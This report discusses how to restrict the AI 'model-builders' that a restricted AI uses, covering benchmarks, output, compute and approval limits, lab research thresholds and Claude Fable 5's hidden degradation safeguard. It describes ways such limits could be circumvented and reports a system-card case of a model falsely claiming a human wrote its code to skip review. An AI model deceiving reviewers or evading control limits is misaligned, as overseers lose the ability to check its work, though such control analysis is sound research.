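For tables of data, a weaker builder loses little accuracy. The language-model builder that Kitharidis and colleagues tested against AutoGluon differed from it by a median of only a thousandth of a percentage point. In the same study, the pretrained predictors did slightly better than the language-model builder, with a median advantage of 0.34 points for the third version of TabPFN and 0.26 for TabICL. Either advantage would give a chemist sorting 1,000 compounds into two classes about three more correct answers.

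The pretrained predictors have weaknesses too. TabPFN's third version could handle only 62 of the 68 tasks and TabICL 67, while AutoGluon and the language-model builder handled all of them. The language-model builder beat TabICL by 0.22 points on average because it did far better on a few tasks. A developer who chooses a fixed menu should therefore include several methods.

The gap may be larger than it looks in the study, because Kitharidis and colleagues used small or inexpensive language models and kept neural networks out of the programs these models wrote. All 68 tasks also involved sorting examples into classes, whereas predicting a band gap means predicting a number. Still, the gains from better descriptors in Cobelli and Sanvito's experiment suggest that a restricted AI that is good at chemistry can make up for some of what its model-builder lacks.

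Limiting the model-builder probably has a greater downside for images, text and sound. MLE-bench, an OpenAI benchmark, consists of 75 past contests from the competition site Kaggle, many of which involve such data. *MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of language-model agents that writes the code for everything from data preparation to the final predictions. The agents develop several solutions in parallel, borrow ideas from one when another stops improving, and gradually concentrate on the best.

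MLEvolve, using Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12 hours on one GPU per contest, did well enough for a medal in 65.3% of the contests, including 80.3% of the easiest group and 46.7% of the hardest. It beat the median human entry in 76% of contests. AIDE, an earlier agent that used OpenAI's o1-preview, earned medals in 17.1% of contests with twice as much time. The agents used different language models, so it is unclear how much of the progress came from better search.

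Du and colleagues compared MLEvolve only with other agents, so their results don't show how a fixed menu would have done. But MLEvolve uses something like a menu, a list of suitable models for each type of task that people compiled from public code and competition sites. When the team removed both this list and the agents' record of earlier attempts, the medal rate on a subset of 22 contests fell from 82% to 68%.

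Medals also exaggerate how much a scientist would lose, because they depend on rank, and a tiny difference in score can separate many contestants. If the restricted AI uses a predictor to choose which compounds to test in a laboratory, a slightly worse predictor means a few more wasted tests. That loss seems acceptable for most work with tabular data. For microscope images or spectra, developers would need either a good menu of pretrained networks or a more powerful model-builder with other limits.

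### Limits on output, targets and computation

One limit is to let the builder return only models of a fixed size and type. For the band-gap order, it could return a file of numbers describing at most 500 decision trees, which together take a chemical formula and output a value in electronvolts. A separate program would reject any file that contained code. A model like this can't store information about earlier compounds or train another model.

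The restriction on type matters more than the one on size, because an optimizer as short as Lion takes up far less space than a random forest. But even a strict restriction on type could allow the planner in the previous section, because the customer decides what the output means. The planner could be a small random forest that scores each proposed experiment between 0 and 1. To exclude it, developers would also have to list the quantities a model may predict.

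Software has to enforce such rules. Kitharidis and colleagues told their language models, in the prompt, to use only four standard programming libraries and to combine at most three learners. The evaluator tried to run every program it received, and the team checked only afterwards whether the models had complied. That was adequate for a benchmark, but it would not stop a builder that ignored its instructions.

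Restricting the output also doesn't stop the model-builder from keeping discoveries for its own use. Developers could therefore bar it from searching for improvements to its own code or the restricted AI's, by making those files read-only and letting searches start only from programs on an approved list. This would rule out systems like Weco's, in which one agent rewrites another.

Deciding which code to protect is difficult. AlphaEvolve's tiling rule made Gemini cheaper to train, even though it was not part of AlphaEvolve or of Gemini's network. If the ban covers every optimizer, compiler and kernel the builder relies on, customers can't request improvements to them even for ordinary scientific work. If it covers only the builder's own files, someone can run the search on similar code and install the result later.

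A builder can also improve without changing its code. MLEvolve records what worked and what failed, then consults those records before its next attempt. The records are about one task, so an operator could erase them after each order and lose little. If a builder kept such records across orders, it could improve with each one.

A cap on computation is easier to enforce because the operator can cut off access to the chips. It works best against discoveries like Lion that need to be tested on larger tasks. A capped builder might find many promising optimizers but be unable to tell which ones work at scale.

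However, a cap that allows ordinary scientific work also allows some discovery of algorithms. The 12 GPU-hours MLEvolve used per contest would be enough to meta-train the learned optimizer Celo2 twice. A builder could also split a large search into many small orders. One of the searches for Lion used about 300 chip-days, which equals 600 orders of 12 chip-hours each, ignoring differences between chips. Developers would therefore need to cap total compute as well as the compute per order, and prevent the builder from carrying results from one order to the next.

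A compute cap becomes less strict as methods improve. If the builder discovers a method that gets the same results with a quarter of the compute, developers have to cut the cap to a quarter of its old value to keep the limit equally strict.

### Separate scoring, readable code and human approval

People could also control the evaluator, so that neither the builder nor the restricted AI can write or change it. Kitharidis and colleagues separated the builder from the evaluator in a similar way. Their language models received the type of task, the approximate number of examples and the number of features of each kind, but not the dataset's name, the meaning of its columns or the measure of success. A separate program held the data and sent back a score or an error message. The best of these builders still matched AutoGluon, so a builder can work well with a table without knowing what it is about.

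Besides making cheating harder, this arrangement would make a person consider the purpose of each order. In the planner example, the AI could replace its own judgement with a model because it could count the successes itself. If a person had to write that test, they could ask what the model was for. But writing tests takes time, as AlphaEvolve's users found. A builder without information about what the data mean can't flag a suspicious order. It may be unable to distinguish a table of an AI's past decisions from any other table, so the person who owns the evaluator has to notice the problem.

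Another option is to require the model-builder to produce readable output, such as a formula or ordinary code. Kitharidis and colleagues' language-model builder returns short Python programs, typically with 12 adjustable settings. A chemist who can program could see how each one prepares the data and which model it trains. This rule would exclude TabPFN and TabICL, which would lower accuracy on tables by roughly 0.3 points. It would also exclude learned optimizers like VeLO.

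Readable code shows how a model is trained but not what it has learned. Ten lines of Python can produce a decision forest with a hundred thousand branches. Readability also doesn't stop an improvement from spreading. The Lion optimizer, for example, is very readable, which makes it easier to add to other training code.

Requiring a person to approve each installation works no matter how the builder found the improvement. The restricted AI could not use a new model, and the builder could not adopt a new optimizer, until a person approved it. AI companies already plan similar controls to protect their models from theft. Anthropic's policy page (2026) describes plans to let only approved software run on staff computers and to require several people to authorise access to a model's weights.

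Approval fails when there are more requests than reviewers can handle. If the restricted AI orders 100 models a day and each review takes half an hour, the reviews take 50 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than six people. Reviewers may also understand each change but miss their combined effect. Some AI systems also try to avoid review. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, lists a case in which the model tried to claim that a human had written its code to skip a second review.

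If the builder finds an optimizer that makes the restricted AI cheaper to retrain, even careful developers have a good reason to approve it. An approval requirement lets them block that feedback path, but they still have to decide that blocking it is worth giving up the savings.

### Research thresholds at three AI companies

The leading AI companies have a related problem with general agents, which are useful partly because of their knowledge of machine learning. The companies allow that knowledge but set thresholds of research ability at which they plan to take stronger precautions. The table summarises the thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (second version, April 2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

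| Threshold | Pace of AI progress | Work that AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Substantially faster than in the past because of AI | Not part of the definition |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Not part of the definition | Everything that any Google team working on AI capabilities does, at about the same cost |
| OpenAI, High | Not part of the definition | As much as a good mid-career research engineer assisting every researcher |
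| OpenAI, Critical | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Or: the work of a research scientist, at a superhuman level |
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI | Or: the work of all its research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost |

Anthropic's doubling is a demanding standard because efficiency gains multiply. In the company's example, computing power and algorithms normally improve threefold each, for a ninefold gain. Progress at twice that pace would produce an 81-fold gain in the same time.

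Google DeepMind recommends strong protection against theft for models at the first threshold and exceptional protection at the second. It also requires a reviewed argument that the risk is acceptable before it releases such a model or uses it internally in high-risk ways, but not before it develops the model further. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but does not promise to follow them if its competitors don't.

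These thresholds would not restrict most model-builders. The search that found Lion, for example, could do only a small part of a research team's work. Google DeepMind expects AI to speed up research through systems of models built into people's work, rather than through a single model. It cites this as a reason not to demand even costlier protection for the weights. This is also a reason to assess a restricted AI together with its builder, since each might fall short of a threshold on its own. Google DeepMind partly does this by testing models with supporting software and by considering how much AI has sped up its own research.

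The companies also largely decide for themselves whether they have reached a threshold. A review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework's limited outside accountability. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* makes a similar complaint about OpenAI, which used outside evaluators to test GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. Anthropic did have METR test Mythos 5 for self-improvement, and both concluded the model was below the threshold.

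Such judgements are getting harder. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had reached an earlier version of its threshold required more subjective assessments than it would like. OpenAI reported in September that its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a human researcher worked, according to Fortune (2026). It also announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. That sounds close to the assistant in OpenAI's High threshold, though an intern may be less capable than a mid-career engineer.

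### Claude Fable 5 and the hidden limit

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards that made it less effective at helping customers develop frontier language models. The safeguards covered the design of AI chips and the systems that prepare and run large-scale training. Fable 5 would still answer requests in these areas, but its help would be deliberately worse and users would get no notice of this.

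The original system card, which Willison quoted the next day, named three possible methods: changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, and fine-tuning a small set of parameters. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic's reason was that recent models could speed up their own development. It did not want to help other developers build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that a technical limit would keep those most willing to break the terms from getting that help.

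Fortune (2026) reported that critics thought a tool should either do what users ask or tell them it won't. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard objected that Anthropic had kept the ability for itself. In a thread that Willison quoted, Howard argued that a company that wants to slow self-improvement should stop using its own top model for frontier research and let everyone else have it. He argued that this would keep the frontier where it was and prevent any company from gaining too much power. Howard himself does not want to slow self-improvement and would rather make it open to everyone.

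Howard's rule might not stop the frontier from advancing, because a rival could use the model to overtake the company that made it. But in his objection he identifies a large gap in the restriction, which limited outside customers while leaving Anthropic free to use Claude to develop its own next model.

Anthropic dropped the secrecy within two days. "We made the wrong tradeoff," the company told Wired, in a statement quoted in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). It explained that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses. Anthropic had chosen a hidden safeguard, which can be narrower, to release the model quickly with few false alarms.

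Anthropic recorded the change in a revised system card dated 11 June. In its apps, flagged requests now go to an older model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Programmers who connect to Claude directly get a refusal with a reason. Anthropic also reports in the card that early prototypes of the hidden version caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, though it had fixed the resulting signs of distress by launch.

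The restriction itself remained. According to Silicon Canals, Anthropic told The Register that the restriction was meant to stop foreign adversaries from using Fable 5 to train competing models faster. That aim is narrower than the system card's concern about the overall pace of AI development. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* praised the quick change but found that it did not fully restore the lost trust.

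A builder with hidden limits would serve a restricted AI particularly badly, because the AI could not tell whether the data, the method or a safeguard had caused a poor model. A visible refusal would at least show the AI's developers that an order had touched on frontier AI development.

Sending requests to an older model reduces the builder's ability without removing it. In Prime Intellect's August test, Opus 4.8 made about half as much progress as Fable 5. Fable 5 made that progress two months after Anthropic introduced the restriction, so the safeguards apparently allow small-scale research on optimizers, the kind of research that produced Lion.
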